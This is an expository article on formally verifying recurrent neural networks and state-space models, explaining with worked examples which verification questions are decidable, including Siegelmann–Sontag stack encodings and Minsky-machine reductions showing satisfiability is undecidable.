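# Formal verification of recurrent and state-space sequence models: what is decidable and what is not

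## What does it mean to verify a sequence model on every input?

A sequence model reads a list of items one at a time, such as the words of a message or the samples of a sound recording, and produces an answer. Recurrent neural networks (RNNs) and state-space models (SSMs) both do this by carrying a fixed-size block of numbers, called the hidden state, from each item to the next. Formally verifying such a model means proving that a precisely stated property holds on every sequence the model could receive. Sequences can be any length, so there are infinitely many of them. For some models and properties, an algorithm can decide whether the property holds, but mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can do so for others. Whether such an algorithm exists often depends on details that look minor, such as how many bits the model uses to store a number.

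The property to be verified must be stated exactly. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, points out that it is extremely hard to write down when a picture shows a dog, and that anyone who could do it would probably not need a neural network. Verification therefore deals with narrower requirements that can be stated exactly, such as that a small change to the input does not flip the classification, or that a credit decision does not depend on a sensitive attribute.

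### The two families of model

An alphabet is a finite set of symbols, and a word is a finite sequence of them. An RNN starts from a fixed vector h_0 and updates it once per symbol. In the version that most of the theory uses, the update is

h_t = ReLU(W h_{t-1} + b(x_t))

where x_t is the symbol at step t, W is a fixed matrix, b(x_t) is a vector that depends only on the symbol, and ReLU replaces every negative entry by zero. Chen, Gilroy and colleagues (2017), in *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers*, study this form with rational weights, which means that a computer can carry out each step without rounding. Other RNNs use a squashing function such as tanh in place of ReLU, or add multiplicative switches, as the long short-term memory network (LSTM) does. To get a yes or no out of an RNN, one adds a function f that maps the last hidden state to 1 (accept) or 0 (reject).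 The set of words that a model accepts is its language.

An SSM is a stack of layers. Each layer computes

h_t = gate(x_t) h_{t-1} + inc(x_t)

z_t = φ(h_t, x_t)

and passes the vectors z_t up to the next layer as its inputs. The gate is a matrix and the increment inc(x_t) is a vector. There is no ReLU in the first line, so for any fixed input the new hidden state is a linear function of the old one, plus a constant. All the non-linearity sits in φ, a small feedforward network that works on each position separately. Alsmann and Lange (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, use this definition with a ReLU network for φ. Their model accepts a word if its output at the last position equals 1.

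In a time-invariant SSM, the gate is the same matrix A for every input. In a diagonal SSM, the gate may change with the input, but its only non-zero entries are on the diagonal, so each coordinate of the hidden state has its own multiplier and the coordinates never mix. *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn, 2024) classifies S4 and RetNet as time-invariant, but not Mamba or Griffin. *On the Expressiveness of State Space Models via Temporal Logics* (Alsmann, Noori and Lange, 2026) gives RetNet as an example of a model whose layers are both time-invariant and diagonal. It also defines mixed models, which stack layers of both kinds. Alsmann, Noori and Lange know of no mixed model in practical use, but any upper limit on what mixed models can do also applies to models with only one kind of layer.

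The weighted finite automaton (WFA), a third and older model, serves as a standard of comparison for both families. A WFA has one matrix T(a) for each symbol a, a row vector λ of initial weights and a column vector ρ of final weights. It assigns the number λ T(a_1) … T(a_n) ρ to the word a_1 … a_n. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (Cotterell, Svete and colleagues, 2024) defines the same number as the sum, over all paths through the automaton that spell the word, of the product of the weights along each path.

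### A model that counts a's minus b's

Take the alphabet {a, b} and a one-layer SSM with a single number as its hidden state. Let h_0 = 0, let the gate be 1, and let the increment be +1 for a and −1 for b. On the word abb the hidden state runs through 1, 0, −1. For the output, use a ReLU formula that Alsmann and Lange employ as a building block:

ReLU(ReLU(h + 1) − 2 ReLU(h))

This gives 1 when h = 0, and 0 when h is any other whole number. The model, which we call D, therefore accepts exactly the words with as many a's as b's. Its gate is constant, and it is diagonal because it has only one entry, so D belongs to both kinds of SSM.

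An RNN with ReLU cannot store a signed count in a single coordinate, because ReLU sets negative values to zero. *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) describes a construction that uses two coordinates for each counter, one for increases and one for decreases, and compares them at the end. With W the identity matrix, b(a) = (1, 0) and b(b) = (0, 1), the word abb gives the states (1, 0), (1, 1), (1, 2), and f accepts if the two entries of the final state are equal. A weighted finite automaton (WFA) with two states can compute the difference directly. Let T(a) have rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), let T(b) have rows (1, −1) and (0, 1), and set λ = (1, 0) and ρ = (0, 1). Multiplying these matrices adds their top-right entries, so abb gets weight 1 − 1 − 1 = −1.

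Satisfiability, also called non-emptiness, is the problem of deciding whether a model accepts at least one word. D is satisfiable because it accepts ab. Universality is the problem of deciding whether a model accepts every word. D is not universal because it rejects a. If a model outputs only 0 or 1, we can reduce universality to satisfiability by replacing the output y with 1 − y. The original model is universal exactly when the new model accepts no word.

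Two models are equivalent if they agree on every word. D and the two-coordinate RNN are equivalent because D's state and the difference between the RNN's coordinates both start at zero, and each symbol changes them by the same amount. An RNN with a single coordinate, h_t = ReLU(h_{t-1} ± 1), that accepts if h = 0 is not equivalent to D. On the word b, it stays at 0 and accepts, while D goes to −1 and rejects. This RNN and D agree on every word in which the b's never outnumber the a's at any point, so testing only such words would not reveal the difference. For models that output probabilities, Chen and colleagues ask whether two RNNs give every string the same weight.

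A model is robust on an input if small changes to that input cannot change its answer. For symbols, a small change can be swapping one letter for another. Such a swap changes D's count by 2, so a single swap turns any word D accepts into one it rejects. For real numbers, a small change means adding noise. Suppose a model's hidden state is the running sum of its inputs, and it accepts if the final sum lies between −1/2 and 1/2. If each number in the input (1, −1) can change by up to ε, the sum can move up to 2ε from 0, so the model is certain to accept exactly when ε ≤ 1/4. For n numbers that sum to 0, the largest safe ε is 1/(2n). Verification tools handle networks for which no such simple calculation is available. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) presents one such tool, Prover, and uses it to prove that a network still classifies a recording of the word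 "stop" correctly under perturbation.

Reachability is the question of whether some run from an allowed start enters a given set of states. D can reach h = 5 by reading aaaaa, but it can never reach h = 1/2, because it starts at a whole number and only adds or subtracts 1. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, study networks that get no input at each step, so only the starting state can vary. They ask whether some x in a region Init reaches a region Acc after some number of applications of the network. They note that the usual robustness check is the same question with a single application, where Init is a box around one data point and Acc is the region where the decision is wrong.

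### From a safety rule to a search for a counterexample

The property to verify is often a rule. In an example from Alsmann and Lange, the model must reject every input that contains a symbol from a set of suspicious symbols. The rule fails exactly when the model accepts some input that contains a suspicious symbol, so checking whether it fails is a satisfiability question.

The translation is mechanical. Give D a third symbol c, the forbidden one, and let D ignore it, with increment 0. Build a new model D′ that runs D and also keeps a second coordinate k, which goes up by 1 whenever c arrives. The expression ReLU(k) − ReLU(k − 1) is 0 if k = 0 and 1 if k is 1 or more. If y is D's output, which is always 0 or 1, let D′ output

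ReLU(y + ReLU(k) − ReLU(k − 1) − 1)

D′ accepts a word exactly when D accepts it and it contains c, so D obeys the rule if and only if D′ accepts nothing. D′ accepts the one-letter word c, so D breaks the rule. We can repair D by making it accept only if its count is 0 and k = 0. The new D′ could accept a word only if k = 0 and k ≥ 1, which is impossible, so the repaired D obeys the rule on words of every length.

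Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2020), in *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, state rules in a more general form. They describe the permitted words by a finite automaton A, a machine with finitely many states and no other memory, and ask whether A accepts every word that the network R accepts, in symbols L(R) ⊆ L(A). A single word in L(R) but outside L(A) shows that R breaks the rule. In their example, R should recognise valid XML documents, and A accepts any text in which each opening tag has a matching closing tag somewhere after it. They prefer inclusion to equality because L(R) = L(A) is possible only if some finite automaton recognises exactly the network's language, which they expect to be rare.

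### Why testing does not answer the question

A single counterexample proves that a property fails, but tests that find none don't rule out failures on longer words, because a network can behave correctly for many steps before it fails. Chen and colleagues construct an RNN with three neurons that puts almost all its probability on the single string of 100 a's. Two of its neurons stay at zero for about the first hundred steps and then control the output. The number 100 is arbitrary, and changing a few weights delays this switch to step one trillion in a network that can still be described in a few lines.

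Ordinary training also produces failures of this sort. Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM on words of the form a^n b^n (n a's followed by n b's) with n up to 100. It scored 100% on a test set of 1,000 words, with n drawn from 0 to 200 and some words off by a letter or two. It counted correctly up to n = 256, but beyond that it began to reject a^n b^n and to accept words with one b too many. The network had learned to count, but imprecisely. A counter that goes up by 0.99 and down by 0.98, for example, is right until the small errors add up.

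Random testing gives a weaker guarantee. Khmelnitsky and colleagues prove that if enough random words turn up no violation, then with high probability another word drawn from the same distribution is unlikely to violate the rule. If 4,603 independent draws are all clean, we can have 99% confidence that the chance of a violation on a random draw is below one in a thousand. This guarantee depends on the distribution. Their sampler stops after each symbol with some fixed probability. If that probability is one in ten, the average word has nine symbols, and fewer than one draw in 10^23 is longer than 512 symbols, which is where the LSTM's errors on a^n b^n begin. For a filter that an attacker is trying to get past, the failure rate on random words matters little, because the attacker picks the word.

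### What an algorithm can decide, and at what cost

A decision problem consists of a set of inputs and a yes-or-no question about each one. For satisfiability, the input is a description of a model, and the question is whether the model accepts some word. The problem is decidable for a class of models if some algorithm halts with the correct answer for every model in the class. It is semi-decidable if some algorithm halts and answers yes whenever the correct answer is yes, and otherwise either answers no or runs forever.

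Satisfiability is at least semi-decidable whenever the inputs are words and the arithmetic is exact on rational numbers. One can run the model on every word in order of length and stop at the first one it accepts. If the model accepts nothing, the search never ends. If a second procedure halted on exactly the models that accept nothing, one could run it alongside the search, and one of the two would always finish, making the problem decidable. So wherever satisfiability is undecidable, as it is for ReLU RNNs in exact arithmetic, any tool that never gives a wrong answer must fail to answer on some models that accept nothing, which are the safe models under the forbidden-symbol rule.

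A reduction is a computable translation of one problem into another that preserves the answers. The construction of D′ reduces the question "does the model break the rule?" to satisfiability. Satisfiability also reduces to that question, because when every symbol of the alphabet is forbidden, the model breaks the rule exactly when it accepts some non-empty word. Checking the forbidden-symbol rule is therefore at least as hard as satisfiability, so if satisfiability is undecidable, checking the rule is too.

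For a decidable problem, the remaining question is how the time or memory needed to solve it grows with n, the length of the problem's description. Polynomial growth means growth like n² or n³, and exponential growth means growth like 2^n.

| Class | What the problems in it require |
|---|---|
| NP | A proposed solution of polynomial length, which a program can check in polynomial time. Finding one may take exponential time with known methods. |
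| PSPACE | An amount of memory that grows polynomially. The running time may still be exponential. |
| NEXPTIME | A proposed solution of up to exponential length, which a program can check in exponential time. |
| EXPSPACE | An amount of memory that grows exponentially. The running time may be doubly exponential, like 2 to the power 2^n. |

Each class contains the ones above it. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it in polynomial time, and complete if it also belongs to the class. NEXPTIME-hard problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm.

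Bollig works through a reduction from 3SAT to a reachability question about neural networks. 3SAT asks whether, given a list of clauses such as "X1 or X2 or X3", each variable can be set to true or false so that every clause holds. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − r1 − r2 − r3) is 0 if all three inputs are 0, and 1 if at least one of them is 1, so a small ReLU network can count the clauses that hold. The inputs could also be fractions, so the network needs an extra output for each of them, ReLU(r − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − r) − 0.5, which is zero only at r = 0 and r = 1. With k clauses, the network can output k while all these extra outputs are zero if and only if the clauses have a solution. Since 3SAT is NP-complete, this reachability question is NP-hard, even for a feedforward network with no recurrence.

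Complexity theory measures running time against the size of the input, so the result also depends on how the input's numbers are written. A length limit of 1,000 takes 1,000 marks in unary but only 10 digits in binary, and ten more binary digits allow a limit about a thousand times larger. An algorithm that writes out a whole word of the maximum length does the same work in either case, but its running time is polynomial in the size of a unary limit and exponential in the size of a binary one.

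### Minsky machines

Many undecidability proofs start from a Minsky machine, a simple device for which no algorithm can decide in general whether it halts. It is a finite program with two counters, each holding a non-negative whole number. In the version that Alsmann and Lange use, each state of the program either adds 1 to a counter and moves to a fixed next state, or tests whether a counter is zero. If the counter is above zero, the machine subtracts 1 and moves to one state. If it is zero, the machine moves to another. The machine starts with both counters at zero and halts if it reaches a designated final state.

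Here is a small one. States q0 and q1 each add 1 to the first counter and lead on to q1 and q2. State q2 looks at the first counter: if it is positive, the machine subtracts 1 and moves to q3, and if it is zero, the machine moves to the final state. State q3 adds 1 to the second counter and returns to q2. Writing the state and then the two counters, the run is

(q0, 0, 0), (q1, 1, 0), (q2, 2, 0), (q3, 1, 0), (q2, 1, 1), (q3, 0, 1), (q2, 0, 2), (final, 0, 2).

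The machine has moved the number 2 from the first counter to the second and halted after seven steps. If q3 added to the first counter instead, the machine would loop between q2 and q3 forever. A reader can see this by inspection, but no algorithm can decide, for every Minsky machine, whether it halts or runs forever. Alsmann and Lange take this theorem from Marvin Minsky's 1967 textbook. With unlimited running time, two counters are enough to simulate any computer program. Sequence models are already close to such machines, since D's hidden state is a counter.

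### Four settings on which the answers depend

How the model stores its numbers matters most often. In exact arithmetic, a hidden state can hold arbitrarily large or arbitrarily precise numbers. In fixed-width arithmetic, every number has the same number of bits, whatever the length of the input. Suppose D runs on 8-bit whole numbers from −128 to 127, and any result above 127 is stored as 127, which is how Alsmann, Noori and Lange assume overflow works. After 200 a's the count is stuck at 127, and 127 b's bring it back to 0, so D accepts a word with 73 more a's than b's. In this arithmetic D has only 256 possible hidden states, so it is a finite automaton. Log-precision arithmetic lies between exact and fixed-width arithmetic. Its number of bits grows with the logarithm of the input length, which is enough to count the symbols of any input correctly.

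Authors use "finite precision" to mean different things. *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) proves that finite-precision ReLU RNNs with one hidden layer are exactly as powerful as finite automata. Weiss and colleagues, however, find that finite-precision ReLU RNNs can count without limit, which no finite automaton can do. Their result depends on a looser definition, spelled out by Sarrof and colleagues, in which the number of bits after the binary point is fixed but the whole-number part can grow without limit. Under that definition, D never overflows.

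Whether the input length is bounded is a separate matter. Over two symbols, there are 2^(n+1) − 2 non-empty words of length at most n. Because this number is finite, trying every word decides satisfiability, even in exact arithmetic. For n = 100, however, there are about 2.5 × 10^30 words, so the question becomes whether a faster algorithm exists.

The architecture determines which hidden states the model can compute. For example, a time-invariant SSM can accept exactly the even-length words of a's by using two coordinates and a gate that swaps them at every step. Alsmann, Noori and Lange prove that a diagonal SSM in fixed-width arithmetic cannot do this if its gate entries are never negative, because its output must eventually stop changing on a long run of the same symbol. All the input-dependent SSMs that Sarrof and colleagues surveyed have non-negative gates. Such a restriction may make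 verification easier, but that would need a separate proof, since a model that cannot do one simple task may still be able to do complicated ones.

Finally, the inputs may be symbols from a finite alphabet or real numbers. A program can list all words over a finite alphabet and check them one by one, which makes satisfiability semi-decidable. The points in a box around a sound recording cannot be listed this way, and even a single step of the model has infinitely many possible inputs, so an algorithm has to handle whole regions at once. This is possible for ReLU networks over a fixed number of steps, because they divide the input space into finitely many pieces and apply a linear map plus a constant on each.

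## Why can no algorithm decide whether a recurrent network accepts some input?

In exact arithmetic, an RNN can carry out any computation that a computer can. For any program, one can build an RNN that accepts some word if and only if the program halts. An algorithm that decided satisfiability for all RNNs would therefore also decide which programs halt, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. The hard part of the proof is representing a program's memory, which has no fixed limit, in a network with a fixed number of units (the coordinates of its hidden state) and a fixed rule for updating them.

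In *Turing Computability with Neural Nets* (1991), Siegelmann and Sontag stored the memory in the digits of the units' values. Each unit takes a weighted sum of all the units, adds a constant, and applies the function clip, which changes negative numbers to 0 and numbers above 1 to 1, and leaves the rest unchanged. Jordan Pollack had already built a network that could run any program, but its units also multiplied one another's values, and researchers tended to think this multiplication was necessary. Siegelmann and Sontag showed that weighted sums with rational weights are enough.

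### A stack stored in one number

A stack is a list that a program can change only at one end, the top. Pushing adds a symbol there and popping removes one. Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, store a stack of bits w_1, w_2, …, w_k, with w_1 on top, as the single number

q = (2w_1 + 1)/4 + (2w_2 + 1)/4² + … + (2w_k + 1)/4^k

In base 4, this number has the digit 1 wherever the stack has a 0, and the digit 3 wherever the stack has a 1. The empty stack is the number 0. The stack 101 becomes 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 55/64, and a unit can work on it with nothing but weighted sums and clipping:

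| Operation | Formula | Result for q = 55/64 |
|---|---|---|
| Read the top bit | clip(4q − 2) | clip(23/16) = 1 |
| Test whether the stack is non-empty | clip(4q) | clip(55/16) = 1, so it is |
| Pop | 4q − 2·top − 1 | 7/16, which encodes 01 |
| Push 0 | q/4 + 1/4 | 119/256, which encodes 0101 |
| Push 1 | q/4 + 3/4 | 247/256, which encodes 1101 |

After the pop, the top bit is clip(4 · 7/16 − 2) = clip(−1/4) = 0, which is correct. A second pop gives 3/4, which encodes the stack 1, and a third gives 0.

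With the digits 1 and 3 in base 4, every stack with a 0 on top lies between 1/4 and 1/2, and every stack with a 1 on top lies between 3/4 and 1. No stack lies between 1/2 and 3/4, and the line 4q − 2 rises from 0 to 1 across that gap. Ordinary binary digits would leave no such gap. The stack 1 would be 0.1 in binary, or 1/2, and the stack 0111…1 would get arbitrarily close to 1/2 from below as it grew longer. To read the top bit, the network would have to output 1 at 1/2 and 0 at numbers arbitrarily close to it, which a network with fixed weights cannot do because its output changes only gradually with its input. Binary would also give the stacks 0 and 00 the same number as the empty stack.

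The gap matters more than the choice of base 4. Cotterell and colleagues use the digits 1 and 3 in base 10 and call the choice somewhat arbitrary. Base 3 is too small because its only non-zero digits are 1 and 2, and the numbers 0.1222…2 come arbitrarily close to 0.2, so the gap disappears.

The 1991 construction was simpler and much slower. Its stacks hold only one kind of symbol, so each stack is a counter, and the network stores a count of s as the binary fraction q = 0.11…1 with s ones. Adding 1 to the count changes q to q/2 + 1/2, subtracting 1 changes it to 2q − 1, and clip(2q) is 0 exactly when the count is zero. Three such counters can simulate any Turing machine, but a count that represents k bits of memory can be as large as 2^k, and reaching 2^k takes 2^k steps.

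### From two stacks to any program

A Turing machine is a finite program that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape, one cell at a time. It can carry out any computation that a computer can. The network stores the tape as two stacks, split just to the left of the cell that the machine is reading. One stack holds the part to the left, with the nearest cell on top, and the other holds the current cell and everything to its right. If the tape reads 10101 and the machine is at the middle cell, the left stack is 01, stored as 7/16, and the right stack is 101, stored as 55/64. If the machine then writes a 0 and moves right, the network pops the right stack, which becomes 7/16, and pushes a 0 on the left stack, which becomes 23/64.

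The network must also keep track of where it is in the program, which it does with units that are always 0 or 1 and mark the current state. To check that several such bits are all 1, it adds them, subtracts a constant, and clips the result. For two bits x and y, clip(x + y − 1) is 1 if both are 1, and 0 otherwise.

The next step looks as if it needs multiplication, because the instruction being executed determines what happens to the stack. If c is a bit that switches an operation on or off, and q is the operation's result, the network needs the product c·q. But c is only ever 0 or 1 and q lies between 0 and 1, so clip(q + c − 1) gives the same answer: q if c = 1, and 0 if c = 0. The network can therefore compute all the possible new stacks side by side (unchanged, 0 pushed, 1 pushed, popped), switch off all but one, and add them up. For a choice between popping (c = 1) and doing nothing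 (c = 0), the new value is

clip(4q − 2·top + 3c − 4) + clip(q − c)

With q = 55/64 this gives 7/16 + 0 for c = 1, and 0 + 55/64 for c = 0.

In the 1992 version, the network takes four steps to simulate one step of the machine, and a machine with s control states needs 12s + 50 units. Siegelmann and Sontag estimated that a universal machine, one that can run any program given to it as data, needs 84 states, so the network needs 1,058 units. In the 1995 journal version, they reduced this to 886 units and simulated one machine step with each network step. Indyk reduced the number of units to 25 in the same year. A single fixed network can run any program, because the program is encoded in the starting value of one unit. Even for that one network, no algorithm can decide from which starting states the simulated program will halt.

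Siegelmann and Sontag also conclude that, for networks that run without input, no algorithm can decide whether a given unit ever takes the value 0, or whether the network ever reaches a state and stays there. The second question arises for networks used as memories, where the starting state is a pattern to look up and the final state is the answer.

Both questions become decidable if the units can only be 0 or 1, because n units then have at most 2^n joint states. Bollig gives the corresponding result for satisfiability as an exercise: the problem is decidable for RNNs whose hidden units use a step function instead of ReLU. The undecidability therefore depends on units that can take infinitely many values and store them exactly. A stack of k bits takes about 2k binary digits, so a standard 64-bit floating-point number, with 53 significant binary digits, can hold only about 26 stack symbols.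 *Refined Kolmogorov Complexity of Analog, Evolving and Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks* (Cabessa and Strozecki, 2023) surveys work showing that analog noise reduces such networks to the power of finite automata or less.

### Networks that stop when their input stops

Siegelmann and Sontag's network keeps computing after its input ends. It has two input lines, one for the data and one that is 1 while data is arriving and 0 afterwards. The network first stores the whole input in a stack, then runs the simulated machine for as long as necessary. Cotterell and colleagues list unlimited computing time and unlimited precision as two somewhat unrealistic assumptions on which the result depends.

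RNNs used to process language have no such time, because they answer right after the last symbol. On a word of 20 symbols, such a network performs 20 updates, so we can find out whether it accepts that word by running it. It cannot simulate a program that needs a million steps on a short input. This limit does not by itself make satisfiability decidable.

No algorithm can decide this because the question covers words of every length, and a longer word gives the network more time to compute. Chen and colleagues use an alphabet with one letter, a, which carries no information. Each a moves a simulated Turing machine forward one step, starting from an empty tape. From Siegelmann and Sontag's theorem they obtain a network with one special unit. If the machine halts after T steps, this unit is 1 at step T and 0 at every other step. If the machine never halts, the unit is always 0. The network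 accepts a word if the unit is 1 when the word ends, so it accepts only the word of T a's if the machine halts, and no word if the machine runs forever. An algorithm that decided whether such a network accepts some word would therefore also decide whether the machine halts, which no algorithm can do for every machine.

One gap remains, since these units clip at 1 and ReLU units do not. Chen and colleagues close it with the identity

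clip(v) = ReLU(v) − ReLU(v − 1)

For v = −1/4 this is 0 − 0, for v = 7/16 it is 7/16 − 0, and for v = 23/16 it is 23/16 − 7/16 = 1. Each clipped unit becomes a pair of ReLU units with the same incoming weights, except that the second has a constant lower by 1. Wherever another unit used the clipped value, it now uses the first of the pair minus the second. If the pair (q_1, q_2) stores a stack, for instance, the pair that reads its top bit is

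ReLU(4q_1 − 4q_2 − 2) and ReLU(4q_1 − 4q_2 − 3)

Subtraction only requires a negative weight, so the result is an ordinary ReLU RNN with twice as many units. Satisfiability is therefore undecidable for ReLU RNNs whose output is read after the last symbol, even with a one-letter alphabet.

Equivalence is undecidable for the same reason. The machine never halts exactly when the network just described is equivalent to one that rejects every word. Chen and colleagues prove the corresponding result for networks that output probabilities. They use the same simulation to show that no algorithm can decide whether such a network's probabilities add up to 1, or whether any string has a probability above a given bound.

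### A proof from probabilistic automata

In the proof by simulation, the input only advances the network from one step to the next, and the network runs a program that has nothing to do with reading words. Bollig gives another proof in which the input symbols matter and the hidden state has a natural meaning, so the result does not depend on this unusual use of an RNN.

A probabilistic finite automaton has finitely many states and moves between them at random, with probabilities that depend on the symbol it reads. Each word then has some probability of taking the automaton from its initial state to a final one. For example, an automaton might have two states, with state 1 as both the initial and the only final state. On *a*, it moves from either state to state 1 with probability 1/3 and to state 2 with probability 2/3. On *b*, it switches to the other state. After reading *ab*, it is in state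 1 with probability 2/3.

To simulate this, an RNN can store the probability of each state in its own unit, but there is an obstacle. The automaton has one table of probabilities for a and another for b, while the RNN has only one matrix W, and the symbol can change nothing but the constant b(x_t). Bollig's solution is to make a copy of each state for each letter, so that the copy records which letter came last. The example then has four states: 1 and 2 after an a, and 1 and 2 after a b. No state has incoming transitions for both letters, so the two tables fit into one matrix without overlapping:

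W has rows (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3), (2/3, 2/3, 2/3, 2/3), (0, 1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 1, 0)

The constant vector for a letter has 0 for the copies that belong to that letter and −1 for the others. Multiplying the starting vector (1, 0, 0, 0) by W gives (1/3, 2/3, 0, 1). If the first letter is a, adding (0, 0, −1, −1) gives (1/3, 2/3, −1, 0), which ReLU turns into (1/3, 2/3, 0, 0). If the next letter is b, the same calculation with (−1, −1, 0, 0) gives (0, 0, 2/3, 1/3). The first and third units are the two copies of state 1, and their sum is 2/3, the correct probability for ab. This works in general because no entry can exceed 1 before the constant vector is added, so ReLU sets any entry to zero once 1 has been subtracted from it.

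The RNN accepts if the total probability of the final states reaches a chosen threshold. To complete the proof, Bollig shows that no algorithm can decide whether a probabilistic automaton has any word that reaches the threshold, by a reduction from Post's correspondence problem, which is known to be undecidable. In that problem, each tile has one string of bits on top and another on the bottom, and the task is to decide whether some sequence of tiles, with repetitions allowed, spells the same string along the top and bottom. For example, suppose tile a has 110 on top and 1 below, and tile b has 1 on top and 101 below. The sequence ab is a solution, because both rows spell 1101.

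An automaton with two states can store a string of bits as a probability. Let p be the probability of being in state 2. It starts at 0, and the transitions are set so that reading a bit u changes p to (p + u)/2. Reading 1101 takes p through 1/2, 3/4, 3/8 and 11/16. In binary, 11/16 is 0.1011, and the digits after the point are the string backwards. Writing 10 for 0 and 11 for 1 makes every string on the tiles begin with 1, so different strings give different probabilities. One automaton reads the top of each tile and another reads the bottom, taking all of a tile's bits in one step.

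The top and bottom automata accept with probabilities t and b. A combined automaton flips a fair coin to run either the top automaton or the bottom one with its answer reversed. It accepts with probability p = (t + 1 − b)/2, which equals 1/2 exactly when the rows match. To turn this equality into a threshold test, a final automaton runs two independent copies of the combined one and accepts if the first accepts and the second does not. Its acceptance probability is p(1 − p), which is 1/4 if p = 1/2 and less than 1/4 otherwise. So some word reaches the threshold 1/4 if and only if the tiles have a solution.

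For the single tile a, t = 3/8 and b = 1/2, so p = 7/16 and p(1 − p) = 63/256, just short of the required 64/256. Longer rows that differ only in their first bits come much closer to 64/256. A network that rounded its numbers would eventually accept rows that do not match, so this proof needs exact arithmetic as much as the simulation of Turing machines does. However, it uses ReLU in the hidden state only to select the table for the current letter, and it does not rely on a large number of computing steps per symbol.

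### How far Rice's theorem reaches

Rice's theorem, a much more general result about computer programs, covers every property that depends only on the function a program computes, not on how the program computes it. No algorithm can decide which programs have such a property, unless all programs have it or none do. *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Dantsin and Wolpert, 2024) proves a version for RNNs. A property is extensional if any two networks that compute the same function either both have it or both lack it. For example, robustness to small changes of the input is extensional, but running time is not. The paper proves that every extensional property of RNNs is undecidable, unless all networks have it or none do.

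The theorem doesn't settle every verification question about RNNs, because it is about what Dantsin and Wolpert call RNN machines, which have much more than a network does. An RNN machine has an unlimited supply of registers for whole numbers, and a program that can add 1 to a register, subtract 1, jump to another instruction and halt. It also has instructions for adding vectors, multiplying a vector by a matrix and applying ReLU. The proof uses the register instructions to show that RNN machines can compute everything a Turing machine can, and these instructions would be enough without any of the neural ones. An RNN machine may also run forever on some inputs.

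A network that stops when its input ends always gives an answer, and Rice's theorem is false for such networks. For example, whether a network accepts the word ab depends only on the function it computes, and some networks accept ab while others don't, yet anyone can decide this property by running the network for two steps. The same property is undecidable for RNN machines, because the machine might never finish processing ab. Rice's theorem does hold for Siegelmann and Sontag's networks that continue after their input, because one can translate any Turing machine into such a network and any such network into a Turing machine.

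For networks that stop with their input, each property needs its own proof. For example, a network is robust on a word if changing any single letter leaves its answer the same. Robustness on one given word is decidable, because there are finitely many changes to try, but robustness on all words is undecidable. To prove this, we build a network over the alphabet {a, b} that simulates one step of a machine for each letter it reads, whichever letter it is. One unit switches to 1 when the machine halts and stays there, another records whether the last letter was a, and the network accepts exactly when both are 1. If the machine never halts, the network rejects every word, so it is robust on all words. If the machine halts, changing the last letter of any sufficiently long word changes the answer, so the network is not robust on those words. An algorithm that decides robustness on all words would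 therefore solve the halting problem.

### Finding an accepted word and proving there is none

The search from the previous section finds an accepted word whenever there is one, and anyone can check that word by running the network. But no algorithm can compute, for every network, a length at which the search can safely stop. If one could, trying all words up to that length would decide satisfiability, which is impossible. So for any computable bound, some networks have a shortest accepted word that exceeds it. Even a small network can require a very long word. One Turing machine with only five states halts after 47,176,870 steps, and a network that simulates it one step per letter accepts no word with fewer than about 47 million letters.

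If a network accepts nothing, there may be no comparable evidence of this, although proofs exist for many such networks. For a one-letter alphabet, it is enough to show that the hidden state returns to an earlier value without the network accepting anything in between, because the network then repeats itself for ever. The looping Minsky machine of the previous section gives such a network. A network that simulates a machine counting upwards for ever also accepts nothing, but its hidden state never repeats. Proving that it accepts nothing requires a different argument, perhaps that no instruction in the simulated program leads to its final state.

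If a proof system never proves anything false and a computer can check its proofs, then there are networks that accept no word but that the system cannot prove accept no word. Otherwise, an algorithm could decide whether any given network accepts some word by searching for an accepted word and for a proof that none exists at the same time. For example, consider a network that simulates a program that goes through all the proofs of standard set theory and halts if it finds a contradiction. The network accepts a word if and only if set theory is inconsistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, if set theory is consistent, no proof in set theory shows that this network accepts nothing.

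That network was constructed deliberately, so it is little evidence about whether a network trained to filter messages will be hard to verify. Undecidability means that no single algorithm can give the correct answer for every network in a class. For any one network, the answer is either yes or no, and someone may still be able to prove which. Dantsin and Wolpert compare this to ordinary software, where people have produced verified programs despite Rice's theorem. An algorithm may also exist for a smaller class that excludes enough of the networks used in these proofs.

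## Why does the linear recurrence of a state-space model not make the question decidable?

The RNN undecidability proof that simulates a program relies on the non-linear function inside the recurrence, which lets the network's next step depend on what it has stored. An SSM's recurrence has no such function. Its gate and increment depend only on the current input, so a layer can add 1 to a count, but it cannot add 1 if the count is zero and subtract 1 otherwise. A higher layer can test whether the count is zero, but layers pass their results only upwards, so the outcome never reaches the layer that keeps the count. An SSM therefore cannot run a program the way Siegelmann and Sontag's network does, but this does not make satisfiability decidable.

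Alsmann and Lange prove that satisfiability, the question of whether an SSM accepts some word, is still undecidable. In their proof, the input word describes a complete run of a Minsky machine, including the result of every test for zero, and the SSM only checks whether the description is correct. The SSM accepts some word exactly when the machine has a run that halts, so an algorithm for satisfiability would also solve the halting problem for Minsky machines, which is undecidable.

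### A word that describes a run

One simple Minsky machine has three states, start, loop and final, and uses only one of its counters. In start, it adds 1 to the counter and moves to loop. In loop, it subtracts 1 and stays there if the counter is positive, or moves to final if the counter is zero. Since the counter begins at zero, the machine adds 1, subtracts 1, moves to final and halts.

The alphabet has one letter for each combination of an action and the state that the machine enters:

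| Letter | Action | State before | State after |
|---|---|---|---|
| u (up) | Add 1 | start | loop |
| d (down) | Subtract 1 | loop | loop |
| e (empty) | Find that the counter is zero | loop | final |

The machine's run is the word ude. Other words describe runs that break the rules. In ue, the machine finds the counter empty when the counter holds 1. In uudde, the machine adds 1 twice, although it can add 1 only in the state start and never returns to that state. The counter values in uudde are 1, 2, 1, 0, 0, which are valid on their own, so the mistake shows only in the order of the states.

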